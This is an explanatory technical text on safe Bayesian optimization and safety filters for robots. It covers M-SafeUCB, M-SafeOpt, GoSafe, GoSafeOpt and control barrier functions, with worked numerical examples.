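If there are good physical reasons to assume that danger is monotone in the safety variable s, the robot can start with a low s at an unfamiliar x and raise it as results come in. Losalka and Scarlett published two algorithms based on this idea. M-SafeUCB is for tasks in which one measurement is both the reward and the danger. M-SafeOpt is for the more common case in which performance and danger are different functions, and it only requires danger to be monotone.

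### Raising s until the upper bound meets the limit

For example, a robot arm polishes a part faster when it presses harder, but the part cracks above a certain force. The robot should therefore get as close to that limit as it can without crossing it. Here s could be the commanded pressure and x the angle of the tool.

M-SafeUCB fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the measured force and calculates its upper bound u(s, x). Before each test, it finds at most one candidate for every x:

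- If u(s, x) equals h for some s, the candidate is the largest such s.
- If u(s, x) is above h for every s, the candidate is s = 0, because the algorithm assumes that s = 0 is safe for every x.
- If u(s, x) is below h for every s, there is no candidate, because the model already certifies the whole range.

The robot then tests the candidate with the largest standard deviation. If no x has a candidate, the robot tests s = 1 at the most uncertain x. Losalka and Scarlett assume that at least one setting is unsafe, so this happens only when a confidence bound has failed.

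An example with two values of x, 0 and 1, shows how the rule works. It uses the model from earlier sections, with a length scale of 1 for both s and x, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01, β = 2 and h = 1.

| Results so far | Candidate at x = 0 | Candidate at x = 1 | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | s = 0, σ = 1 | s = 0, σ = 1 | x = 0, s = 0 |
| Danger of 0 at x = 0, s = 0 | s = 0.53, σ = 0.50 | s = 0, σ = 0.80 | x = 1, s = 0 |
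| Also a danger of 0.4 at x = 1, s = 0 | s = 0.53, σ = 0.50 | s = 0.30, σ = 0.31 | x = 0, s = 0.53 |

After the first test, the upper bound at x = 1 is 1.59 even for s = 0, so the robot has to start there with the most cautious setting. The second test gives 0.4, which is higher than the result at x = 0, so the candidate at x = 1 is lower. The robot returns to x = 0 for its third test because it is less certain about the danger there.

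After the tests, M-SafeUCB returns a map of the safe region. For each setting, it takes the lowest upper bound from any round. For each x, it then finds the largest s at which this lowest bound is at most h, and includes all settings from 0 up to that s in the map.

One of the functions on which Losalka and Scarlett tested the algorithm has a boundary that is easy to calculate:

g(s, x) = (1 + s)(1 + cos 10x), with h = 2

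Here s runs from 0 to 1 and x from 0 to 2. Setting g = 2 gives the highest safe s, 2/(1 + cos 10x) − 1, as long as that value is at most 1.

| 10x | Danger at s = 0 | Highest safe s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| π/3 | 1.5 | 1/3 |
| π/2 | 1 | 1 |
| π | 0 | 1 |

The boundary falls again after 10x = 3π/2 and reaches 0 at 2π, so it rises and falls about three times over the range of x. M-SafeUCB found the boundary almost exactly in 100 tests.

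At x = 0, the danger is exactly at the limit even when s = 0. A valid upper bound is never below the true danger, so the model cannot show that any setting there is below the limit. The robot can test this x only because s = 0 is assumed to be safe. This is harmless for a computed function without noise, but on a real robot an engineer should check that s = 0 leaves a margin at every x.

### Why the algorithm needs no expanders

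SafeOpt has to look for expanders because a promising setting may lie so far inside the safe region that testing it would not enlarge the region. M-SafeUCB's candidates, apart from the fallback at s = 0, are already at the edge of what the model certifies as safe. If a test at the edge shows less danger than the model's upper bound, the edge moves to a higher s. With 200 values of s and 200 of x, SafeOpt may have to check thousands of safe settings to see whether a good result would certify a new one, while M-SafeUCB chooses among at most 200 candidates.

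The candidates at the edge also share the same upper bound on reward, h. The Safe-UCB rule picks the highest upper bound, so it would not distinguish between them, and careless tie-breaking could keep the robot at a few values of x. Picking the largest standard deviation spreads the tests over all the candidates at the edge.

Monotonicity also removes the gaps that can stop SafeOpt. For each x, the safe values of s form a single interval that starts at 0. If danger changes continuously, the robot can reach any safe setting by lowering s to 0, changing x and raising s again. The arm in an earlier section could never reach its best gain of 8, because gains around 5 made it vibrate dangerously. A speed limit could solve this if every gain were safe at zero speed and danger never fell as the limit rose. The arm could then switch to a gain of 8 while stationary and speed up gradually.

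### Two guarantees

The theory measures regret against h, because the best safe outcome is a reward exactly at the limit. The regret of test t is therefore h − g(s_t, x_t). When the confidence bounds hold, a short argument limits it. The upper bound at the tested setting is at least h, and it exceeds the true value by at most twice β times the standard deviation, so

h − g(s_t, x_t) ≤ u(s_t, x_t) − g(s_t, x_t) ≤ 2β_t σ_{t−1}(s_t, x_t)

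As in the proof for SafeOpt, the limit on total information keeps the standard deviations from staying large. Adding them up over T tests gives

cumulative regret ≤ 2β_T √(4(T + 2)γ_T)

where γ_T is the maximum information gain. For the squared-exponential kernel this grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per test goes to zero.

Low regret alone does not make a search useful, because the robot could get it by choosing one x and raising s until the danger reached the limit. The second theorem therefore covers the whole map. With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned region contains no unsafe setting, and every safe setting that it leaves out has a danger within ε of the limit, where

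ε = 2β_T √(8γ_T / T)

Rearranging gives T = 32β_T²γ_T/ε², which is 800,000 tests when β_T = 5, ε = 0.1 and the information gain γ_T is only 10. Like the bound for SafeOpt, this formula is not useful for planning how many tests to run.

Unlike SafeOpt's bound, the bound for M-SafeUCB doesn't depend on the size of the grid. But part of this improvement is due to SafeOpt's bound being loose. Losalka and Scarlett describe a "fairly trivial" method with a slightly better guarantee than SafeOpt's. The method tests every known safe setting until the estimate of its value is accurate enough, expands the safe region using a Lipschitz constant, and repeats. The difference between the bounds for SafeOpt and M-SafeUCB is a poor guide to how many tests either algorithm would need on a robot.

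M-SafeUCB looks for a candidate at every value of x, so computing time grows with the number of values. For large or continuous ranges, Losalka and Scarlett suggest drawing 500 or 1,000 values of x at random before each test and searching only those. They do not claim that the theorems still hold for this version.

### When only the danger is monotone

Most robots do not perform best at the safety limit. For example, a mobile robot becomes more dangerous as its speed increases, but it may deliver most reliably at a moderate speed. An engineer could still use M-SafeUCB to map the safe region and then look for the best setting inside it, but the robot would run many tests to find the highest safe speed at values of x where it performs badly at any speed.

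M-SafeOpt avoids much of this by comparing possible performance with the best performance found so far. It uses separate models for performance f and danger g, and it needs two more constants. L_f is the most that performance can rise per unit of s, and L′_g is the least that danger must rise per unit of s. In each round the algorithm takes these steps:

1. It certifies every setting whose upper bound on danger is at most h, along with s = 0 for every x. The highest certified s at a given x is called the edge here.
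2. It calculates the highest s that could still be safe. It starts from the lower bound on danger at the edge and lets danger rise as slowly as L′_g permits until it reaches h.
3. It eliminates an x if neither its certified settings nor the possible extension could beat the best guaranteed performance, which is the highest lower bound on performance of any certified setting.
4. It treats the edge at a remaining x as an expander only if the extension could beat the best guaranteed performance.
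5. At each remaining x it also picks the s, at or below the edge, with the highest upper bound on performance. This is the possible maximiser for that x.
6. It tests the expander or possible maximiser with the largest uncertainty. For a possible maximiser, the uncertainty is βσ for performance. For an expander, it is the larger of the βσ for performance and the βσ for danger.

Suppose h = 1, L′_g = 0.5 and L_f = 2, and the best guaranteed performance so far is 0.9. At some x the edge is at s = 0.4, where the danger is at least 0.8 and the performance is at most 0.3. Danger can rise by at most 0.2 before it reaches h, so the highest s that could still be safe is 0.4 + 0.2/0.5 = 0.8. Performance could then reach 0.3 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.1, which is above 0.9, so it is worth trying to expand.

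Suppose later tests do not move the edge but show that the danger there is at least 0.95. The highest s that could be safe and the highest possible performance then both fall to 0.5. Because this is below 0.9, there is no benefit in testing beyond the edge at this x. If none of the certified settings there could reach 0.9 either, M-SafeOpt eliminates this x.

SafeOpt-MC lacks this comparison, because without any structure in the danger function a good setting might lie beyond any part of the edge.

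The two constants also appear in the regret bound, which is at most a fixed multiple of

(1 + L_f/L′_g)(β_g√(Tγ_g) + β_f√(Tγ_f))

where the subscripts refer to the performance and danger models. If the danger at the edge is uncertain by 0.1 and L′_g is 0.5, the position of the limit is uncertain by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in s. With L_f = 2, that could be worth 0.4 in performance. The ratio L_f/L′_g therefore converts uncertainty about danger into lost performance.

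Losalka and Scarlett argue that a bound of this kind requires some such assumptions. Suppose the danger stays at 0.999 over a wide range of s and then crosses a limit of 1. If the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot needs 10,000 runs at one setting to bring the standard error down to 0.001. Until then it can't tell where the safe range ends, and the best performance may be at that end. A minimum growth rate for danger rules this out. The limit on L_f rules out a jump in performance just before the boundary, where a tiny error in locating the boundary would greatly reduce performance.

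The polishing example can fail the first condition. The cosine function above does fail it, because its danger is 0 for every s when 10x = π. M-SafeUCB allows a flat danger function because it measures regret in units of danger. If the robot stops too early on a flat stretch, the danger is only slightly lower than it could have been, and so is the reward.

A variant of step 6 multiplies the uncertainty about danger by L_f/L′_g. Its choices stay the same if the engineer records tilt in radians instead of degrees, while the original rule's choices may change. Losalka and Scarlett used the original rule in their experiments because engineers may not have good estimates of L_f and L′_g.

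What counts as regret depends on what the engineer wants. If the robot can use any x, only the best setting overall matters, and each test loses the difference between that setting's performance and its own. But an engineer may want the best speed for every payload, where x is the payload. Two measures then matter:

- the difference between the tested performance and the best safe performance for the payload in that test
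- the largest difference, over all payloads, between the best safe performance and the performance of the algorithm's current best guess

Testing the same payload every time could make the first measure small, but the robot would learn little about the other payloads. Thorough exploration could make the second measure small even if the tests themselves performed badly. For this goal, M-SafeOpt eliminates no payload, and it expands at a payload only if doing so could improve on the best known speed for that payload. The same form of regret bound holds for both measures.

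### Tests on functions and simulated pendulums

The two papers compare the algorithms with SafeOpt or SafeOpt-MC and with PredVar. Like Schreiter's method, PredVar tests the most uncertain of the certified settings. Each search ran five times.

| Problem | Algorithm | β | Regret compared with the other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of one drug at different ages | M-SafeUCB | 5 | tended to be lowest |
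| (1 + s)(1 + cos 10x) | M-SafeUCB | 5 | similar to SafeOpt, lower than PredVar |
| A less regular oscillating function | M-SafeUCB | 10 | similar to SafeOpt, lower than PredVar |
| s² + x₁² + x₂² | M-SafeUCB | not stated | mostly as in the two-variable problems |
| Pendulum that must not swing past upright | M-SafeUCB | not stated | closely matched by SafeOpt |
| Effect and toxicity of two drugs | M-SafeOpt | 3 | lower than both others |
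| A performance function with three local peaks | M-SafeOpt | 3 | lower than both others |
| A performance function of three variables | M-SafeOpt | 3 | lower than both others |
| Pendulum with a limit on its rotation speed | M-SafeOpt | 3 | similar to SafeOpt-MC, lower than PredVar |

Neither paper reports an unsafe test by its own algorithm. In the M-SafeUCB experiments, SafeOpt and PredVar also respected the limit and found the safe region about equally well, so M-SafeUCB's advantages were mainly lower regret and shorter computing time. SafeOpt could need more than ten times as much computation, and the difference grew with the number of variables. The extra computation matters more in long searches with many variables than in short ones like the drone's.

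The pendulum simulations are the closest either paper comes to a robot. In both experiments, x is the starting angle, s is the initial push, and the simulation runs for 100 steps. For M-SafeUCB, the score is negative if the pendulum stays short of upright, zero if it comes to rest exactly upright, and positive if it swings past. The limit is zero, so the best push is the largest safe one.

For M-SafeOpt, Losalka and Scarlett used a separate danger score, the highest rotation speed during the run, with a limit of 9. They also added noise with a variance of 0.05 to both scores, while their other tests had no measurement noise. On both pendulums, SafeOpt or its multi-constraint version did about as well as the new algorithm, so the new algorithm's clearest advantages are on the test functions that least resemble a robot.

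SafeOpt's performance depended on its Lipschitz constant. Losalka and Scarlett calculated this constant from the true function, which an engineer could not do because the function would be unknown. They used it only to find expanders and relied on the confidence bounds for safety. When they divided the constant by a factor between 2 and 5, SafeOpt's regret became much worse because too many settings looked like expanders. When the constant was too high, few settings looked like expanders, and SafeOpt behaved much like M-SafeUCB but took far longer to compute.

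M-SafeOpt had a similar advantage, because Losalka and Scarlett calculated L_f and L′_g from the true functions too. When they instead doubled L_f and halved L′_g, or used a factor of 5 rather than 2, the search eliminated values of x less readily and regret fell more slowly. Errors in the opposite direction made regret fall faster on these functions, but on others they could eliminate the x that contains the best setting. The software for the experiments lets an eliminated x return if later results justify it. Wrong constants cannot make a test unsafe, because M-SafeOpt uses them only to decide which tests are worthwhile.

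Losalka and Scarlett also gave SafeOpt-MC the monotone edge as its set of expanders, so comparing it with M-SafeOpt doesn't measure the value of monotonicity itself. The difference in regret comes from M-SafeOpt's elimination and limited expansion.

The theorems' guarantees did not apply to any of these searches, because the searches used constant values of β and re-estimated the kernel's length scales along the way. The good safety record covers only nine fairly smooth problems, eight of them without measurement noise.

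A search of preprints found no test of either algorithm on a physical robot and no later extension, although one may have appeared elsewhere. The results are also hard to compare with those of other safe methods because researchers tend to choose their own test problems. Stenger and colleagues call the lack of standard benchmark problems for control a significant gap, and they have started a small collection of tuning tasks called TuneControl.

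### If the variable is not monotone

The vibrating robot from the previous section has a danger of 0.3 at s = 0.4, 1.2 at s = 0.5 and 0.5 at s = 0.6, and the limit is 1. Suppose an engineer has run it at s = 0.4 and s = 0.6 and then starts a search that treats s as monotone. The model has a length scale of 0.1, a prior variance of 1, a noise variance of 0.01 and β = 2.

The upper bound on danger is 0.69 at s = 0.6 but 1.62 at s = 0.5, because the two tests provide little information about the setting between them. The Gaussian process alone would therefore rule out s = 0.5. The highest s it certifies is about 0.626.

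M-SafeUCB would test s = 0.626. The upper bound there equals the limit, so the safety of the test depends only on how reliable the confidence bound is, whether or not danger is monotone. But when the algorithm finishes, it returns everything from 0 to the edge as safe, including s = 0.5, which is unsafe. An operator worried about the robot might well turn it down from 0.6 to 0.5 and make it vibrate.

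M-SafeOpt can make this mistake during the search. In step 5 it chooses from every s up to the edge without checking the upper bound on danger at the chosen setting. If s = 0.5 has the highest upper bound on performance, M-SafeOpt may test it and exceed the limit.

| What the algorithm does | What makes it safe |
|---|---|
| M-SafeUCB tests an s where the upper bound equals h | the confidence bound |
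| M-SafeUCB tests s = 1 when every upper bound is below h | the confidence bound |
| Either algorithm tests s = 0 without a certificate | the assumption that s = 0 is safe |
| M-SafeUCB returns all settings below the edge | monotonicity |
| M-SafeOpt tests a certified edge above s = 0 | the confidence bound |
| M-SafeOpt tests a possible maximiser below the edge | monotonicity, unless the confidence bound also certifies that setting |

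If the monotonicity assumption is false, the proof of M-SafeUCB's regret bound still works because it uses only the upper bound at each tested setting, but the proof that the returned map is accurate fails because it uses monotonicity directly. M-SafeOpt can lose performance as well as safety. If danger falls again at higher s, its estimate of the highest s that could be safe may be too low, and it may eliminate the x with the best setting.

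An engineer who is unsure about monotonicity can make both algorithms safer by restricting M-SafeUCB to returning settings whose own upper bound is at most h, and M-SafeOpt to choosing its possible maximisers from such settings. In the example, both would then exclude s = 0.5 until closer tests showed that it was safe. The engineer would lose some settings that monotonicity alone would have certified, and would still need a good reason to believe that s = 0 is safe for every x.

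### Building monotonicity into the model

In both algorithms, the Gaussian process still allows danger to fall as s rises. Under a squared-exponential prior, the slope in s at any setting is normally distributed around zero, so it is as likely to be negative as positive. For example, in the model with a length scale of 1, suppose that a test at s = 0 returns 0.2 and a test at s = 0.5 returns 0 because of noise. The model then predicts a danger of −0.14 at s = 1, although the engineer is sure that danger cannot fall.

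A monotone Gaussian process excludes functions that fall. One way to build it uses the fact that the slope of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process. With the squared-exponential kernel, the covariance between the slope in s at one setting and the danger at another is

−((s − s′)/ℓ²) k(θ, θ′)

where s belongs to the first setting and s′ to the second. The engineer chooses a set of points and requires the slope at each of them to be zero or positive. The computer then updates the model with this condition as well as the test results.

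With this condition, the predictions no longer follow a normal distribution, so the simple formulas for the mean and variance do not apply, and the computer has to approximate them, for instance by drawing many random functions. The slope can still be negative between the chosen points. The usual formula for β applies to the ordinary model, so the safety guarantee does not carry over automatically. Losalka and Scarlett note that two earlier approaches to Bayesian optimization with monotone functions, by Li and colleagues in 2017 and by Wang and Welch in 2018, do not deal with safety constraints.

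A much simpler method keeps the ordinary model and tightens its bounds afterwards. If danger never falls as s rises, the danger at s is at most the danger at any higher s′. The lowest upper bound at or above s is therefore also a valid upper bound for s itself:

u*(s, x) = the smallest u(s′, x) over all s′ ≥ s

For the vibrating robot, this lowers the upper bound at s = 0.5 from 1.62 to 0.69. If danger is monotone, the new bounds are valid whenever the original ones are. Danger isn't monotone for this robot, and the tightened bound certifies a dangerous setting as safe.

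A monotone Gaussian process would be wrong about s = 0.5 in the same way. If M-SafeUCB used one, the upper bounds that protect its ordinary tests would then depend on monotonicity too. The benefit would be limited when testing higher speeds, because monotonicity means that danger cannot fall as s rises but doesn't restrict how steeply it can rise. The length scale would therefore still limit how far the robot can raise s in one step.

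### Learning each option separately

Gaussian processes share information between values of x, which helps only if neighbouring values behave alike. This is a reasonable assumption for a gain, but three different grippers may have little in common. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) treats each x as a separate option with its own adjustable level. In its example, a trial compares several drugs, and the level is the dose. The aim is to find which drug works best at its highest safe dose, using only safe doses during the trial.

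Their simpler algorithm assumes that danger and reward are both proportional to the level a. It works in rounds and halves an accuracy ε each time, starting at 1/2. In each round it tests every remaining option repeatedly at its current safe level and estimates μ, the danger per unit of level. The next safe level is

a_new = h / (μ + ε/a_old)

unless this is below the starting level or above the highest level allowed. The algorithm drops an option once another is certainly better, and it stops when one is left.

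Suppose that an engineer compares two grippers. The limit is 1, the starting level is 0.2, the noise is 0.1 and the acceptable probability of failure is 5 percent. For a gripper whose danger is exactly equal to its level, and with accurate estimates, the first four rounds go like this:

| Round | Tests of this gripper | Safe level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 11 | 0.81 |
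| 4 | 44 | 0.93 |

The level rises quickly because the algorithm relies on a straight line. It goes from 0.29 to 0.53 without testing anything in between, so it could fail to anticipate a vibration at a particular speed.

Wang and colleagues also have an algorithm for curves, which assumes that danger rises strictly with the level but by at most 1 per unit, and that reward never falls. If the danger is 0.6, the level can therefore rise by at least 0.4 before the danger reaches 1. To guarantee that the algorithm finds the best option, they allow tests slightly over the limit h, up to h + ε_safe. An engineer who cannot accept this would have to lower h by ε_safe.

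Learning each option separately requires no assumption about how similar the options are, but the number of tests grows with the number of options. The four rounds in the table take 59 tests. With 200 values of a gain instead of two grippers, the same four rounds would take more than 11,800 tests if the algorithm could not drop any value early. M-SafeUCB mapped the safe region for 200 values of x in 100 tests, although the tests had no noise and the functions changed smoothly with x.

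## Stopping a test before it causes damage

The algorithms described so far decide before a run whether a setting is safe, and the robot then completes the run whatever happens. An engineer would press the stop button if a robot arm started to shake. A computer can react faster if it measures the robot's state during the run and can switch to a backup controller, a trusted controller that prevents safety violations. The robot can then try a setting that isn't known to be safe, as long as at every moment of the run it could still recover by switching to the backup controller.

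Interrupting a test also lets a search cross gaps between safe regions. The arm from earlier sections vibrated at gains around 5, but its best gain was 8. With a gain of 1 as the backup, the arm could start a run at 8 and return to 1 if a vibration began to grow. If the run finished normally, the engineer would know that 8 was safe without having tested any gain in between.

The hard part is choosing when to switch to the backup. The computer has to switch while the backup can still prevent the violation, but if it switches too early, the robot learns nothing about the new setting.

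### GoSafe step by step

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) extends SafeOpt so that the robot learns which states it can recover from. A state x consists of the robot's positions and velocities. *GoSafe* replaces the danger g(θ) with g(θ, x), the highest danger in a run that starts in state x and uses setting θ. If g(θ, x) is at most h, θ is a valid backup for state x.

The model learns about pairs of settings and states. A safe pair (θ, x) certifies another pair (θ′, x′) when

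u(θ, x) + L_θ × distance(θ, θ′) + L_x × (distance(x, x′) + μ) ≤ h

where u is the upper bound on danger. The constants L_θ and L_x limit how fast danger changes with the setting and with the starting state. The algorithm works on a grid of states, and μ allows for the distance between the true state and the nearest grid point.

The search then has four parts:

1. **Local search.** The robot runs SafeOpt from its normal starting state until it has explored the safe region around the seed.
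2. **Learning where recovery is possible.** The robot starts runs from other states, using only settings that the model certifies for those states. This produces a recoverable region, in which every state has at least one known backup.
3. **Trying an uncertified setting.** The robot starts inside the recoverable region with the most uncertain setting that the model has not certified. The computer checks the robot's state throughout the run.
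4. **Switching or accepting.** If the state reaches the edge of the recoverable region, the computer switches to a backup certified for that state. If the run ends without a switch, the setting joins the safe set, and the robot explores around it by returning to local search.

Trying uncertified settings before learning the recoverable region would waste runs, because the region would be small and the computer would interrupt almost all of them. An interrupted setting may still be safe, so when the recoverable region grows, the algorithm checks whether the region now includes the state at which each earlier run stopped. If it does, the algorithm allows that setting to be tried again.

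Under SafeOpt's assumptions, and with continuous measurement of the state, all runs stay safe with probability at least 1 − δ. The search is also guaranteed to find the best safe setting overall, provided that the robot using that setting from its normal start never touches the edge of the largest recoverable region it can safely learn. If the best setting swings an arm safely but faster than any backup is known to handle, the computer will interrupt it every time, and the search will return a slower setting.

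Baumann and colleagues tested the method on a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pole hinged at its end. They tuned two gains, one for the pole's angle and one for the arm's, and required both angles to stay within 90 degrees. The computer measured the state only 50 times a second, instead of the usual 1,000, so the method needed a wide safety margin. The computer switched to the backup when its cautious prediction of the angles under the backup came within 1 radian (57 degrees) of either limit.

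The robot used 20 tests for local search and 100 to learn where it could recover. The backup stopped most of the later tests, but eventually one setting completed its test and revealed a second safe region. The best controller in that region was slightly better than the best one SafeOpt could find, and the pole never fell in any of the searches.

Constrained Bayesian optimization, which discourages violations without forbidding them, found a similar controller after 28 tests with 10 failures in one search, and after 18 tests with 7 failures in another. GoSafe ran more than 100 extra tests to avoid these failures. The extra tests are not worthwhile for a pendulum that survives a fall, but they could be for a robot that breaks.

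### Using every safe run as a source of backups

Learning the recoverable region becomes impractical when the state has many components. The position and velocity of a robot arm's hand take six numbers to describe. A grid with 20 values for each number has 64 million states, and adding three gains with 20 values each would give about 500 billion pairs of state and gains.

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2022) avoids this exploration by reusing runs the robot has already made. If the state contains everything that affects the robot's future motion, how the robot reached that state doesn't matter. A setting that completed a safe run from the normal start is therefore a valid backup for every state along that run. Each ordinary test in the local search supplies backups for many states without extra tests.

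During a run with an uncertified setting, the computer looks for a stored backup θ_s and state x_s that satisfy

u(θ_s) + L_x × (distance(x, x_s) + Ξ) ≤ h

Here x is the current state and Ξ is the farthest the state can move before the next measurement. The run continues while at least one stored pair passes. If none passes, the computer switches to the backup with the largest safety margin.

For example, let h = 1, u(θ_s) = 0.4, L_x = 2 and Ξ = 0.05. The run can continue while the state is within 0.25 of x_s, because 0.4 + 2 × (0.25 + 0.05) = 1. The condition includes Ξ because a state that is 0.25 away at one measurement can be up to 0.30 away at the next. The backup's danger from there is at most 1, so the backup still works even if the computer switches one measurement late.

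The method works only if safety is measured by the worst moment of the run. It would not work for a limit on the total heat a motor produces. An uncertified setting could use 70 percent of the allowance before the robot switches to the backup, and the backup could use another 60 percent, which would put the total over the limit.

GoSafeOpt finds the best safe setting if two conditions hold. Some uncertified setting must let the robot complete a run without moving too far from the stored states, and SafeOpt's small safe steps must lead from that setting to the best one. Sukhija and colleagues argue that this is often true because good settings tend to take the robot through states similar to those it visits under other safe settings. It is less likely when the best solution is quite different, such as moving an arm around the other side of an obstacle.

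In practice, the search alternates a fixed number of local tests with a fixed number of global ones, which try settings not yet certified as safe. On a small simulated problem with two safe regions, five local tests per round improved performance faster than ten, because the search found the better region sooner. With only one local test for every ten global ones, the search got stuck because it had too few backups for tests of new settings to finish.

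The main experiments used a Franka Emika Panda, an arm with seven joints. The table compares GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt on the first task and with a version of SafeOpt that handles more parameters on the others.

| Task | Parameters | Searches | Unsafe tests with GoSafeOpt | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target, simulated | 2 | 20 of 200 tests | about 0.1% | much better than SafeOpt, which barely improved on its seed |
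| Follow a path, simulated | 4 | 20 of 200 tests | none | better |
| Follow a path near a wall, real arm | 3 | 3 of 50 tests | none | better |

Roughly four out of 4,000 tests in the first task were unsafe. They all happened during local search, which uses no backup, so interruption did not cause them. SafeOpt had no unsafe tests on any of the three tasks. GoSafeOpt's advantage over SafeOpt was therefore a better final setting rather than a safer search.

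On the real arm, the three parameters scaled the manufacturer's gains in each direction by a factor between 0 and 1.2. The search started at 0.6 for all three. The computer checked every hundredth of a second whether to switch to the backup, and in one recorded case the backup turned the arm away when an uncertified setting drove it towards the wall. The final factors were 1.2 in the two horizontal directions, and the arm followed its path more accurately than with the manufacturer's settings. Higher gains might have done even better, since 1.2 was the highest factor allowed.

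Sukhija and colleagues could not show that the real arm had separate safe regions. The global tests may have helped only by jumping ahead within one region that SafeOpt would have crossed slowly. They also used a constant β of 3 and chose the kernel with the help of a simulator, so the theorem did not strictly cover these tests.

### Correcting a command instead of ending the test

When GoSafe or GoSafeOpt switches to a backup, the backup controls the robot for the rest of the run. A safety filter, which sits between the controller and the motors, intervenes less because it changes only the commands that would be unsafe. Unlike GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, however, it requires a model of how commands move the robot.

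Consider a robot driving straight towards a wall. Let d be its distance from the wall and u its commanded speed towards it (no longer an upper confidence bound). If the robot moves exactly as commanded, the distance changes at the rate

ḋ = −u

A control barrier condition limits how fast the robot may use up its remaining distance:

ḋ ≥ −αd

Substituting the first equation into the second gives −u ≥ −αd, or

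u ≤ αd

With d = 0.5 metres and α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 1 metre per second. At 0.25 metres, it is 0.5 metres per second. A robot that always drives at the limit is d₀e^(−αt) from the wall after t seconds, where d₀ is its starting distance. If it starts 0.5 metres away, it is 6.8 centimetres from the wall after one second and 0.9 centimetres after two, and in theory it never reaches the wall.

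The filter applies the lower of the requested speed and αd. If the controller requests 0.6 metres per second, the filter changes nothing until the robot is 0.3 metres from the wall.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) describes the general method. The engineer replaces distance with a smooth function b(x) that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones, and requires ḃ ≥ −αb or a similar condition. At each time step, the computer picks the command that meets this condition and is closest to the one requested. Some earlier methods required that b never decrease, which would stop the robot from moving any closer to the wall.

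A higher α lets the robot approach faster but requires harder braking. A robot following the limit u = αd slows down at a rate of αu, which is 2 metres per second squared when α is 2 per second and the speed is 1 metre per second. The simple condition assumes that the robot can always brake at the required rate.

A predictive safety filter accounts for braking by checking for a complete stopping plan. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the computer simulates a fixed number of steps ahead to find a series of commands that starts as close as possible to the requested one, respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as standing still. The robot carries out only the first command, and the computer then plans again. If it finds no new plan, the robot continues with the rest of the last valid one.

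The table compares the two filters in the robot-and-wall example. The predictive filter allows a speed if the robot can hold it for 0.1 seconds and then stop before the wall, braking at 2 metres per second squared.

| Distance from wall | Barrier limit, α = 2 | Predictive limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| 1 m | 2.0 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| 2 m | 4.0 m/s | 2.64 m/s |

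The barrier condition is more cautious than necessary close to the wall but dangerous two metres away, where it allows a speed of 4 metres per second even though the robot would then need 4 metres to stop. An engineer can fix this by including the braking distance in the barrier function, for example with b = d − v²/(2a), where d is the distance to the wall, v the robot's actual speed and a its maximum deceleration. Such a function is hard to find for a robot with many joints. The predictive filter does not need one, but it has to solve a planning problem at every step. Wabersich and Zeilinger demonstrated their filter only on a simulated pendulum.

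### Filters on real robots in 2025 and 2026

Filters have since run on wheeled, four-legged and humanoid robots, though few of the studies report many hardware trials. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) has one of the clearest comparisons. A delivery robot moving at constant speed had to get through ten random arrangements of obstacles with each method. It completed all ten with either of two learned barrier filters, seven with the best unfiltered planner, and at most four with each of two simpler planners. The filters corrected one of those simpler planners, so adding a filter made a large difference. The lead over the best planner is less certain, because two equally good methods would produce a ten-to-seven gap in that direction about one time in ten.

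The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero during these runs, which means the robot briefly broke the filter's condition. It did not hit anything, because the researchers had treated the obstacles as larger than they were.

Predictive filters can also control where a robot puts its feet. In *Shield-Loco* (2026), a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot walked through clutter while an external computer moved planned footsteps off objects and into gaps between them. All the hardware runs succeeded. When the filter predicted further ahead, its corrections were gentler, presumably because it detected problems earlier. A separate onboard controller kept the robot stable even when the planning was slow.

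*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applied a barrier filter to TOCABI, a humanoid with 33 joints. The tests covered balancing on one leg, keeping both hands within set boundaries and avoiding obstacles under remote control. The filter uses a simplified model of the robot's motion and allows for the difference between that model and the real machine.

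### When the model is wrong

Some model errors do little harm. If the robot always moves 20 percent faster than commanded, the barrier condition still holds with an α of 2.4 instead of 2, and the robot still never reaches the wall. A steady push is worse. Suppose that a slope carries the robot towards the wall at 0.1 metres per second on top of its commanded speed. At the limit, the distance then changes at the rate

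ḋ = −αd − 0.1

which settles at d = −0.1/α, or 5 centimetres past the point where the robot should have stopped.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed robot stays inside a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. In the example, the engineer can measure d from a line 5 centimetres in front of the wall. If the robot crosses that line, d becomes negative and the filter commands it to back away, which requires some space between the line and the wall. Ames and colleagues describe this tendency to return to the safe set as a practical benefit of the method.

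Disturbances that vary at random need a probabilistic margin. In *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025), a Go2 walked a three-metre course with a slippery, sideways-sloping ramp. It consistently slid out of the permitted area both without a filter and with a barrier filter that assumed no disturbance. With a filter that allowed for random disturbances, it succeeded in four of five runs. This is a clear improvement, but one failure in five would be far too many if leaving the area meant falling off a ledge.

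Predictive filters can allow for model error by tightening the limits for later steps of the plan, where the prediction is less certain. GoSafe and GoSafeOpt don't use a model of the robot's motion, but they rely on L_x, the assumed limit on how fast danger rises with distance from a stored state. If danger rises faster than that, the computer may switch to a backup controller too late.

### When measurements arrive late

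A robot that approaches a wall at 1 metre per second with measurements 0.1 seconds old is 10 centimetres closer than it appears. If u_max is its highest speed and τ the delay, a safe condition is

u ≤ α(d_measured − u_max τ)

At a measured distance of 0.5 metres, this lowers the limit from 1 to 0.8 metres per second. If the robot also holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the total delay is 0.2 seconds and the limit falls to 0.6 metres per second.

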